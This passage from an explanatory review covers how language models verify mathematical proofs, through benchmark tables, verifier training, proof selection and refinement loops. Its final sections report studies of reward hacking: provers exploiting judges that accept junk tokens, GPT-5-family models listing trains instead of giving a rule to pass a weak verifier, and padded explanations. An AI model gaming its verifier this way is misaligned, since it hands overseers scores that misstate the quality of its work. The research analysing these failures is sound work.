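The proving scores depend on the team's own verifier, which accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of flawed ones on a held-out set. At those rates, a model whose proofs were valid 77% of the time would score about 64.5. The actual scores are probably less distorted than this, because the held-out proofs were chosen to be hard to judge. If the verifier had accepted 15% of all flawed proofs, as it did on the held-out set, gpt-oss-120b would very likely have scored higher than 2.2 on the doctoral problems.

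### The matched comparison

The team compared each model's proving and checking on the 31 doctoral-level problems that the two tests share, which come with 91 proofs to check. The scores below are percentages, and those for flawed proofs include credit for the model's reasons.

| Model | Proving | Valid proofs accepted | Score on flawed proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
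| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.7 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.1 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34.4 | 80.4 | 49.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.8 | 92.4 | 44.5 | 60.1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 21.8 | 96.1 | 33.7 | 49.9 |
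| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |
| Rank correlation with proving | | −0.492 | 0.784 | 0.214 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two scores rank the models in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Better provers were clearly better at rejecting flawed proofs, but they also tended to reject more valid ones, so proving skill is a poor predictor of the overall checking score.

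The result may mean that finding an error uses much the same skill as writing a rigorous proof. But a model can also reject more flawed proofs by being stricter, and the negative correlation for valid proofs suggests that strictness explains part of the result. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly half of the valid proofs. Using the arithmetic mean of the two checking columns instead of the harmonic mean changes the overall correlation from 0.214 to about −0.16.

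The samples are also small. With 11 models, a rank correlation has to reach roughly ±0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the 0.784 does. Two of the 11 are GPT-5.5 at different effort levels, and dropping the lower-effort one raises the overall correlation to 0.38. Dropping the two weakest provers instead changes it to −0.44. Most of the acceptance rates are consistent with a set of 23 valid proofs, each judged four times. If that is the set, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. So the link between proving and rejecting flawed proofs is fairly believable, but the overall correlation is very uncertain, even in its sign.

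gpt-oss-120b, in the last row, proved only about 6% of these problems, yet it accepted 96% of the valid proofs and at most 68% of the flawed ones. It could therefore partly distinguish valid proofs from flawed ones on problems it could almost never solve. This supports a gap in the accuracy sense without relying on correlations, though a verifier that accepts two-thirds of flawed proofs isn't much use by itself.

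Other studies find that models differ less as checkers than as provers. Naik and colleagues found a modest gap between small and frontier models, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports that the best cheap open-weight judges matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost.

### Errors made and errors missed

*AdvancedMathBench* also sorts the errors in GPT-5.5's failed proofs and in the flawed proofs that it accepted:

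| Type of error | In GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs | In the 112 flawed proofs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, such as trying to disprove a true statement | 41 | 11 |
| Unsupported assumption or misused theorem | 12 | 1 |
| Reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim | 26 | 74 |
| Structure, such as a missing case | 2 | 25 |
| Other | 13 | 1 |

When GPT-5.5 fails to prove a theorem, it has usually taken the wrong approach from the start. It rarely leaves out a case in its own proofs, but it often overlooks a missing case when checking someone else's. The team concludes that avoiding an error and detecting it are different abilities.

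This may be right, but the table doesn't establish it, because the paper doesn't say how many errors of each type the 888 proofs contain. If most of the flawed proofs had reasoning errors, then most of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted would too, even if it caught every type equally often. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Intern-S2-Preview-35B is safer because both judged the same proofs. Intern-S2-Preview-35B missed 152 reasoning errors and 59 structural ones, about twice as many of each as GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5, the stronger prover, was better at detecting both.

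Of the 74 reasoning errors that GPT-5.5 missed, 51 were unjustified leaps. A strong prover may be especially prone to overlooking these because it can fill in the missing argument itself. Naik and colleagues saw verifiers do this.

There is also evidence of the opposite pattern. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check proofs in a stripped-down logical notation, and used a program to determine which steps were valid. Models, even the top ones, often wrote an invalid inference in the middle of a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it by itself.

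These results are easier to reconcile once we consider how the two tests present errors. Models in *AdvancedMathBench* have to find an unmarked fault in a long argument, while the models Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested were shown only the faulty inference. Models seem to find it easier to judge a step than to notice that it needs judging, which would also help explain why splitting a proof into modules worked for Barkallah and colleagues.

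### Training a checker

The team behind *AdvancedMathBench* turned Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the weakest provers in the comparison, into the verifier that marks the proving test. They measured each addition on 94 held-out proofs, counting only verdicts:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
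| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With more valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| *GPT-5.5 (highest effort), untrained for the task* | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Rewarding a verifier for its reasons resembles DeepSeek's meta-verification, except that here the judge compares the verifier's analysis with an expert's notes. Missing an error therefore lowers the verifier's reward, but it didn't under DeepSeek's rating.

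The largest gain, nearly 13 points, came from adding about 1,200 valid proofs. The expert-labelled proofs were mostly flawed, and training on them had taught the model to reject too many proofs. The team produced the valid proofs by having models repair flawed ones using the experts' corrections, then keeping those that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro approved. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the verifier less strict.

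Still, the final version accepts slightly more valid proofs than the original and rejects far more flawed ones, which greater strictness alone can't explain. Training can apparently turn a mediocre prover into a good checker, at least on familiar problems.

The verifier learned from about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs of the benchmark's own problems, so the problems may already have been familiar to it even though the held-out proofs were new. According to the paper, only this pipeline is given a reference solution, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 appears uneven. The proofs were also selected partly because the original model had trouble judging them, so its starting score of 61.5 is probably lower than it would be on an ordinary sample.

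*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia study that appeared at ICML 2026, gives a more sceptical account of what such training teaches. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on the human labels of the Open Proof Corpus, then tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 contests, taking the majority of five judgments on each proof. After training, 54% of the proofs the model accepted were valid, up from 23%, and it still accepted 95% of the valid proofs.

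They also gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half the solutions reached the right answer. Training made the model much stricter on these solutions but not noticeably better at telling right from wrong. Before training, 60% of the solutions it accepted had the right answer, and afterwards 63% did, a difference within the noise. The share of right-answer solutions that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. These figures imply that its acceptance of wrong-answer solutions fell from about 44% to 10%.

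Some of those rejections may have been deserved, because a right answer can rest on a bad argument. But accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always a mistake, and such solutions made up about the same share of those the model accepted after training as before. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model learned to spot missing justifications and other features of style, but learned little about the mathematics.

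Another of their results supports this. An untrained copy of the model, prompted to check each step strictly, did about as well on the contest proofs as the trained one. Of the proofs the untrained copy accepted, 58% were valid, and it accepted 87% of all the valid proofs. Training did make the model less sensitive to its prompt, which is useful in practice.

*AdvancedMathBench* reports no test of this kind with final answers, so some of its verifier's gain could also come from style. Rewarding the verifier for correct reasons should reduce this effect, because it is hard to match an expert's note about a particular step by style alone.

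### Choosing among eight proofs

Checking can be useful even to a model that checks no better than it proves. The best-of-n experiment in the Open Proof Corpus tests usefulness directly. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem and then choose one, and compared four ways of choosing:

- It labels each proof correct or incorrect, and any proof labelled correct can be chosen.
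- It marks each proof from 0 to 7, and a proof with the highest mark wins.
- It compares proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons.
- It compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons, and the proof with the highest rating wins.

The last method turns the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a proof with rating r₁ beats one with rating r₂ with probability

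> 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one rating point means winning about 73% of the time. The method picks the ratings that make the observed results most likely.

Human judges had graded all eight proofs for 60 of the problems. A proof picked at random was valid 26% of the time. Choosing by direct labelling or marking raised this to about 36%, and comparing every pair raised it to 47%. The knockout scored about three points lower than comparing every pair. On a larger set of 134 problems, comparing every pair gained 17 points. In this experiment, the human judges didn't see o4-mini's summaries of possible faults, so that the same model couldn't influence both the choice and the grade.

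This is a clear gap in the usefulness sense, and it is more robust than the corpus's accuracy figures. Mahdavi and colleagues showed that a judge can score well on the corpus's test proofs without following the mathematics. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text scored 75%, more than Claude Sonnet 4. It could use the facts that geometry proofs are usually wrong and that proofs by OpenAI's models, which are right more often, have a recognisable layout. Neither clue helps a judge choose among eight proofs of the same problem by the same model.

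### Poor judges of their own proofs

In the same paper, Dekoninck and colleagues report that models are bad at judging their own proofs. They had four models judge their own proofs and each other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.4% of its own proofs correctly, o4-mini 81.3% and o3 76.9%. Each of these three was less accurate on its own proofs than on those of any other model in the comparison. Qwen3-235B, which judged 84.4% of its own proofs correctly, was the exception.

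Each of the other judges was more accurate on the same proofs, so the difficulty of judging these three models' proofs can't be the whole explanation. But for Gemini and o4-mini the closest comparison differs by only 0.6 points, while each figure is uncertain by about five points. The pattern across the three models is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a later study of university-level proofs, found little sign of favouritism as an explanation. It estimates how much higher a judge marks proofs from its own model family, after allowing for the human grade and the judge's general strictness. The effect was +0.033 for Gemini, practically zero for Claude and −0.014 for DeepSeek, all small compared with the judges' general tendency to mark too high. Because the estimate covers whole families, it doesn't rule out another explanation, that a model misses its own mistakes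 for the same reason it made them.

Although o4-mini is a poor judge of its own proofs, it can still gain a lot from choosing among them, because the two findings use different comparisons. The first compares its accuracy on its own proofs with its accuracy on other models' proofs. The second compares its choice with a random one, and being right 81% of the time is enough to do much better than random.

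Suppose, using invented numbers, that all eight proofs are flawed on half the problems and 52% are valid on the other half, so a random proof is valid 26% of the time. If o4-mini accepts 81% of its valid proofs and rejects 81% of its flawed ones, choosing at random among the proofs it accepts would succeed about 41% of the time. With an outside judge that is right 87% of the time, this would rise to about 44%. In this example, self-judging is 15 points better than choosing at random from all eight proofs and three points worse than using the outside judge.

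In this example, the same judge would reach about 60% if every problem had the same 26% chance of a valid proof. The actual gain is smaller, possibly because a large share of the problems have no valid proof for the judge to choose.

Comparing proofs in pairs may also suit a self-judging model because it forces the model to look for a difference between them, and any leniency applies to both. If the model instead marks its own proofs one at a time and does so too generously, several of the eight will get top marks and the choice between them will be down to luck. This fits the finding that labelling and marking stopped improving after five proofs, while the tournaments kept improving up to eight.

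### Selection with more computation

Mahdavi and colleagues used two newer models to rerun the comparison between judging proofs in pairs and grading them singly. The better method depended on the model and the set of proofs. They averaged 32 judgments of each proof, whereas Dekoninck and colleagues' simpler methods graded each proof directly, and the extra judgments probably closed much of the gap between the two approaches. The gains stopped beyond about 32 judgments.

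One of the two test sets has only 29 problems, and just 14 of those have a valid proof to find. A single problem changes the score by 3.4 points, so the set is too small to reliably distinguish methods with similar scores.

Both methods require many model calls when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among 256 proofs takes 32,640 comparisons, and judging each proof 32 times takes 8,192 judgments. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore combined the methods, which reduced the total to roughly 750 calls. A knockout first narrows the field to 16, then the model judges each remaining proof 32 times and picks the one with the best average.

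They tried this with GPT-OSS-120B on Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which is near the limit of what the model can prove. The combined method chose a valid proof half the time, while their baseline with the knockout method never did. This is only one problem, but checking helped the model where it most needs help, on a problem it can solve but usually doesn't.

### Difficult problems and strong generators

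How much checking helps depends on the problem and on who wrote the proof. Zhou and colleagues varied these separately, using problems that call for a checkable answer rather than a proof. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often 15 models solved it.

Verifiers accepted right answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong answers. In individual cases, Zhou and colleagues found verifiers solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. A verifier that works this way has no real advantage over a prover, and on a hard problem it is more likely to get the answer wrong itself and so reject a right one.

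The strength of the generator mainly affected how well wrong answers were detected. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to mathematics problems, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to detect. Strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

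As a result, filtering helped weak and medium-strength generators most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o's verdicts cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Zhou and colleagues also compared each model's solving skill with its balanced accuracy as a verifier and found a strong overall correlation, unlike the matched comparison in *AdvancedMathBench*. The difference probably comes from the choice of models and problems. Zhou and colleagues' open models ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the smallest were bad at both solving and verifying. The correlation was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as solving skill increased. *AdvancedMathBench* tests mostly strong models on difficult problems, so these results would predict a weak correlation there.

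A verifier much stronger than the generator can still fail on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs written by the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. The proofs were for Problems 5 and 6, the hardest to solve of the 2025 USAMO problems they used. Every proof had a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five judgments nor supplying a reference solution fixed this.

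## What happens when proofs are optimised to pass a checker

GPT-5 accepted seven of GPT-OSS-120B's 48 flawed proofs, although the proofs were not optimised to pass GPT-5's checks. Many provers, however, adapt to their verifier. In a refinement loop, a model revises each proof in response to the verifier's criticism until the verifier accepts it. Training changes the prover itself so that its proofs score higher. In both cases, the verifier checks proofs unlike the ones on which researchers measured its accuracy.

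Suppose a model writes 100 first drafts, each with several faults that the verifier reliably finds. Thirty of the drafts also have a fault that it can't find. The verifier rejects all 100, so its false acceptance rate is 0%. The model then fixes every reported fault. The verifier accepts all 100 revised proofs, including all 30 that are still flawed, so its false acceptance rate is now 100%. The verifier hasn't changed, but the revisions removed only the faults it could find.

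This loop is still worth running, because it turns 100 flawed drafts into 70 valid proofs. Problems that the model can't solve are more troublesome. The model can't close the gap in its proof, but it may reword the passage until the verifier no longer flags it. Any proof the verifier accepts for such a problem is flawed.

### Huang and Yang's loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, showed how much a loop can achieve with general-purpose models. One model plays every role, without tools or further training:

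1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above finding the answer, and asks for partial results if the model can't solve the problem.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first attempt, so this step gives it room to continue.
3. Acting as a verifier, it checks the solution step by step without repairing anything. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
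4. Optionally, it reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes five checks, and gives up if serious problems persist.

In step 5 of Huang and Yang's pipeline, if the model disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage to avoid misunderstanding. They compare this to an author answering a mistaken referee. The rewriting should improve a correct proof, but it could also make a wrong passage more persuasive.

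The loop solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had given the same models 32 attempts at each problem and let them choose the best. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. The two tests didn't use equal computation, since Huang and Yang ran the whole loop repeatedly to get a correct solution. But MathArena later tested the loop on a 2025 contest for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

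Huang and Yang also write that their verifier rarely misses a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. Both claims are impressions from long use, unsupported by measurements.

### Accepted but wrong

Luong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, up to 100 times per problem, until a run returned a solution. For 28 of the problems, a run returned a solution that the loop's own verifier had passed five times in a row.

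At least 21 of the 28 solutions accepted after five passes (75%) had errors. Human experts gave the loop's solutions 52 of the 210 available points (24.8%), which is enough for at most seven solutions with full marks. The loop still helped a little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6% without it.

Dang and colleagues found much less trouble with a single run of the loop on the same 30 problems. The loop accepted no solution for 15 of them. ProofAutoGrader, the automatic marker that Luong's team built, gave full marks to 14 of the 15 accepted solutions and zero to the other.

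The number of attempts explains part of the difference. If each run on an unsolvable problem has a 3% chance of ending in a false acceptance, 100 runs have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. Luong and colleagues kept trying the hardest problems until a proof passed, while Dang and colleagues left them unfinished.

ProofAutoGrader marked 14 solutions correct after one run, while the experts accepted at most seven after many. Extra attempts don't explain that difference, and leniency in ProofAutoGrader is the likelier reason. Luong and colleagues warn that it tends to overestimate scores, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reveal all the false acceptances in the earlier test. The experts' figure is therefore better evidence, though it describes the loop under harsh conditions, with very hard problems and up to 100 chances to go wrong.

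Dang and colleagues found one false acceptance. The solution began with an admission that it was incomplete. It claimed only two partial results and left the last step, ruling out one kind of function, unproved. When they ran the verifier on this solution 20 more times, it accepted the solution six times, but it never accepted the version with the admission deleted. They infer that the admission led the verifier to check only whether the partial results were correct, not whether they solved the problem.

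The solver's prompt had asked for this kind of admission, so two sensible instructions together created a loophole, which better wording could probably close. A solution that passes six checks in 20 would pass five in a row only about once in 400 tries, so this false acceptance was probably also partly luck.

### Stalled progress and shared mistakes

Dang and colleagues describe two ways these loops fail. In a "cognitive plateau", the verifier keeps finding real gaps, the prover can't close them, and the marks stop rising. In a "cognitive well", the revisions converge on a wrong proof that both prover and verifier accept. On one problem, their loop, run without its main safeguard, gave 6 out of 7 to a completely incorrect solution and then made no further progress.

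They attribute these failures partly to using a grader's marks as a measure of progress. They think a grader may be able to judge whether a proof is right but not how close it is to being right, so following the marks can lead the prover towards a proof that nobody could complete. Their loop makes little use of the marks beyond breaking ties and recognising a perfect score. Instead, the grader gives the prover a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions.

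The main safeguard is to take doubtful claims out of the proof and test them separately:

1. The model writes four solutions, and a separate copy grades each one. If any solution gets full marks in three independent gradings, the loop stops.
2. Otherwise, the model picks up to three unproved statements on which its best attempts depend, and writes each as a problem that makes sense on its own.
3. Fresh copies of the model, which haven't seen the original attempts, try to prove each statement. Other copies try to prove its negation.
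4. If one side succeeds and the other fails, the result goes into a shared memory. If both succeed or both fail, the loop records the statement as unresolved.
5. The model writes new solutions with this memory available. One of the four starts from nothing, in case the others are all pursuing the same bad idea.

The loop repeats this up to three times. On difficult problems, Dang and colleagues run two copies of the whole system and have a final judge choose between the results.

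The method would suit the flawed proof that no n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. The proof's doubtful statement is that if p is a prime factor of an odd number n, then n and p − 1 have no common factor. A fresh copy of the model trying to prove the negation would only need to find n = 21 and p = 7. The prover would then need to abandon the statement or find an extra condition that makes it true. But the model would have to leave out the impossible assumption that n divides 2ⁿ − 1, or the statement could pass the test.

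### How much the extra step helps

Dang and colleagues tested the step by removing it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. Without the extracted statements, it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as much computation on every problem as the full system spent on its hardest one. Ten repeat runs with another model, Gemini 3 Flash, suggest that scores typically vary by about five points between runs, so the 21-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

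The step also works with other models. The full system scored 87.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 a problem, and raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 23.8% in a single call to 85.7%. ProofAutoGrader gave all these marks, and its leniency would be worrying if it were the only grader. But human graders also marked one complete run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and another with Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores were consistent with the automatic ones.

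The reason the step works is less clear. Dang and colleagues think the surrounding proof contaminates the model's judgment, so they tested 73 extracted statements with and without it. The model settled 30 when it saw only the statement, and 25 when it also saw the original problem and two earlier attempts. They emphasise that 20 of the 30 successes became failures with the added context. But given the totals, 15 of the 43 failures must have become successes, which means much of the change is random variation, and the difference between 30 and 25 could easily be chance. They also didn't test whether irrelevant text of the same length would do the same harm.

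The 21-point gain may therefore come mostly from extracting a statement, which makes the model spell out what its proof needs, and from trying to prove the negation, which gives it a reason to look for counterexamples. Naik and colleagues' prompts, which found errors that a general prompt missed, also included a search for counterexamples.

### A strict grader inside a loop

False acceptances do more harm than false rejections in an optimisation loop, so the best grader for the loop may score poorly on an ordinary test. Dang and colleagues used the expert-marked solutions in IMO-GradingBench to test three graders, all built on Gemini 2.5 Pro: their own strict grader, the same grader with three attempts at the problem to read, and ProofAutoGrader with a reference solution.

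In the table below, accuracy is the share of solutions that a grader put in the correct one of four classes. A false acceptance is a score of at least 6 points for a solution that experts gave 5 or less. The last two columns are illustrative and assume that each round produces one proof with a 10% chance of being valid, and that the loop stops when a proof passes three independent gradings.

| Grader | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Chance that the final proof is valid | Average rounds |
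|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 28.1% | 17.2% | 26.1% | 90% | 22 |
| Strict, with three attempts to read | 49.8% | 26.9% | 8.8% | 81% | 11 |
| ProofAutoGrader | 59.4% | 31.7% | 6.2% | 74% | 9 |

The strict grader's accuracy is barely better than guessing, but it gives the most trustworthy final proof. It needs more than twice as many rounds to find one, which is reasonable if each round takes little compute. More than a third of its classification errors are harmless in a loop, because they confuse hopeless solutions with partial ones, and the loop rejects both. The illustration makes all three graders look better than they are, because it treats repeated gradings as independent when they aren't.

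Dang and colleagues report that the strict grader worked better in their system than the version with three attempts to read, although they don't give the scores. They only predict that ProofAutoGrader would do worse. It needs a reference solution, which a loop working on a new problem wouldn't have.

Moshkov and colleagues provide better data on complete loops. They ran each version of Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 development problems, with the same version writing, revising and checking the proofs for up to eight rounds. A proof had to satisfy at least 60 checks without a single objection. The jury of three outside models then marked the results:

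| Version in every role | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's marks for accepted proofs | Jury's marks for all 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 145 of 161 | 162 of 210 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23 | 152 of 161 | 180 of 210 |
| Fine-tuned | 21 | 147 of 147 | 165 of 210 |

These loops did far better than Huang and Yang's on IMO-ProofBench. The fine-tuned version is the strictest of the three verifiers, and the jury found no faults in the proofs it accepted, even after several rounds of revision. So repeated revision doesn't inevitably end in a cognitive well. The version trained by reinforcement learning got the highest total, though, despite being less strict. The jury may also have missed some faults, since at the 2026 IMO it gave too much credit to the same proofs that Nvidia's own verifiers did.

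One of those IMO problems also suggests that verifiers' marks can sometimes track progress. Nvidia left its system running on Problem 6 after the deadline. More than eight hours into the search, it found a new proof that its verifiers rejected but scored higher than the submitted one. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 points, while the official graders had given the submitted proof 1. This is a single case, and the mathematicians didn't have the official marking scheme.

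### Training on a flawed reward

In a refinement loop, an error that the verifier misses affects only one proof, but reinforcement learning makes the prover more likely to repeat it. A prover that learns to exploit its verifier in this way is reward hacking. Several papers from 2026 study how reward hacking starts, mostly on small tasks where researchers can easily tell whether a response is right.

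Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Its reward came from language models that compared its answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accepted junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers found that they could predict which piece of junk the model would exploit first from

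> exposure = (how often the model writes it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. A flaw that a judge nearly always accepts can therefore do little harm at first if the model rarely produces it. Exposure was less predictive later in the runs, when patterns that the judge accepted more often sometimes took over.

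The judges' accuracy on a fixed set was a very poor guide to whether the model would exploit them. One judge scored 97.9% and another 93.3%, but in three runs against each on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge every time and the other only once. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept the particular junk that the model produced.

Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. On a hard problem, a worthless proof that the checker accepts is often the only attempt that gets any reward, so the method reinforces it strongly.

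In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect of difficulty in models that had already been trained. They gave a model descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule to tell them apart, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak verifier checked only whether the answer gave each of these trains the right label. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes listed the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule, and did this more on harder tasks. GPT-5-mini did it 84 times at high reasoning effort and never at low effort.

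To see whether training could cause this, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the weak verifier learned to list trains by name. The other verifier renamed the trains before checking the rule, so a list of the old names failed, and the copy trained with it didn't learn the trick. Renaming works because a correct rule doesn't depend on what the trains are called, but there is no equally simple test for a written proof.

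A model can also hide weak reasons among good ones. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), models with about 4 billion parameters explained why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. One verifier rewarded explanations whose reasons were enough to settle the decision and didn't penalise irrelevant reasons. The model trained with it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight reasons where three would do. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Using a language model as the judge caused no such damage in this setting, so a learned judge isn't always worse than a fixed rule.

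### Which errors matter most

Verifiers with the same overall error rate can have very different effects on training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which a verifier for arithmetic wrongly rewarded answers with a particular feature. When it always rewarded the word "python", training collapsed. When it rewarded the word 80% of the time, training slowed badly but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the flaw and learned almost normally. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews many such experiments and finds the same pattern. Random errors mostly delay learning, while false acceptances that a model can deliberately trigger cause learning to stall or collapse.

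Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out mathematically when a rising reward hides falling quality. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%. The reward has gone up, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 45% to 40%. With a fixed verifier whose reward is steadily rising, correctness falls whenever

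> p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is the loss from accepted responses getting worse, and the right side is the gain from more responses being accepted.

They also prove that the size of q can't be determined from the training record. The record contains the responses and the verifier's verdicts, which would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. Someone has to audit some of the accepted responses to find out. In their experiments, which included a small language-model task, using audits to correct the training led to fewer accepted errors and more correct responses.

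### From toy tasks to proofs

The result about training records carries over to proofs most directly, because it doesn't depend on the task. A lab needs mathematicians, or at least a different, reliable verifier, to check a sample of the proofs its own verifier accepts.

The experimental results apply less well to proofs. In most of these tasks, a single trick earns a reward on almost any problem, while a false proof usually has to be tailored to its theorem. Tricks are also easier to learn when the verifier accepts them consistently, and a language model reading proofs is often inconsistent. This inconsistency might prevent some kinds of hacking, but it wouldn't stop a prover from exploiting errors that the verifier consistently misses.

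Proofs may be more vulnerable in other ways. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the junk patterns in their model, because it had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Provers already write unjustified leaps, which were also the most common reasoning error that GPT-5.5 missed when checking proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. According to the exposure formula, training should first reinforce errors that are common and often accepted. Labs also train provers on hard problems, where an accepted flawed proof may be the only attempt that earns a reward.

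The experiment with "python" also offers only limited reassurance about proofs. An arithmetic model could presumably give up a trick that worked half the time because it could learn to get the right answer, which was always rewarded. A prover has no better option on a theorem it can't prove, so it would gain from repeating a flawed proof that passes half the time.

Direct evidence from provers is mixed. MiniMax's earlier prover learned to fool its single judge. But when an experienced evaluator from QED-Nano's team read a sample of its proofs, Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini 3 Pro, which had marked the model's test results. Moshkov and colleagues also trained their prover with a reward based largely on DeepSeek's. As the training reward rose, so did GPT-5.5's marks for the prover's solutions to 133 separate problems. If the prover had only been learning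 to fool its own judge, those marks probably wouldn't have risen much. But GPT-5.5 also misses some kinds of error, and marking by an independent model can't replace human marking.

DeepSeek's results are the strongest reason to doubt that these loops must end in shared mistakes. Shao and colleagues report that when the generator they trained couldn't solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof. If the generator had merely learned to agree with its verifier, it should have approved these flawed proofs.

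This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the model fell short of a complete solution on only four problems across the three contests. The search also required 64 clean checks, while Huang and Yang's loop required five. A flaw that each check has a 10% chance of catching would get past five checks 59% of the time, but would almost never get past 64. DeepSeek's model could therefore have been fairly easy to fool in a single check and still have rejected every bad proof. Running Huang and Yang's loop with 64 checks would help show how much of DeepSeek's advantage came from training the verifier and how much from using it more often.
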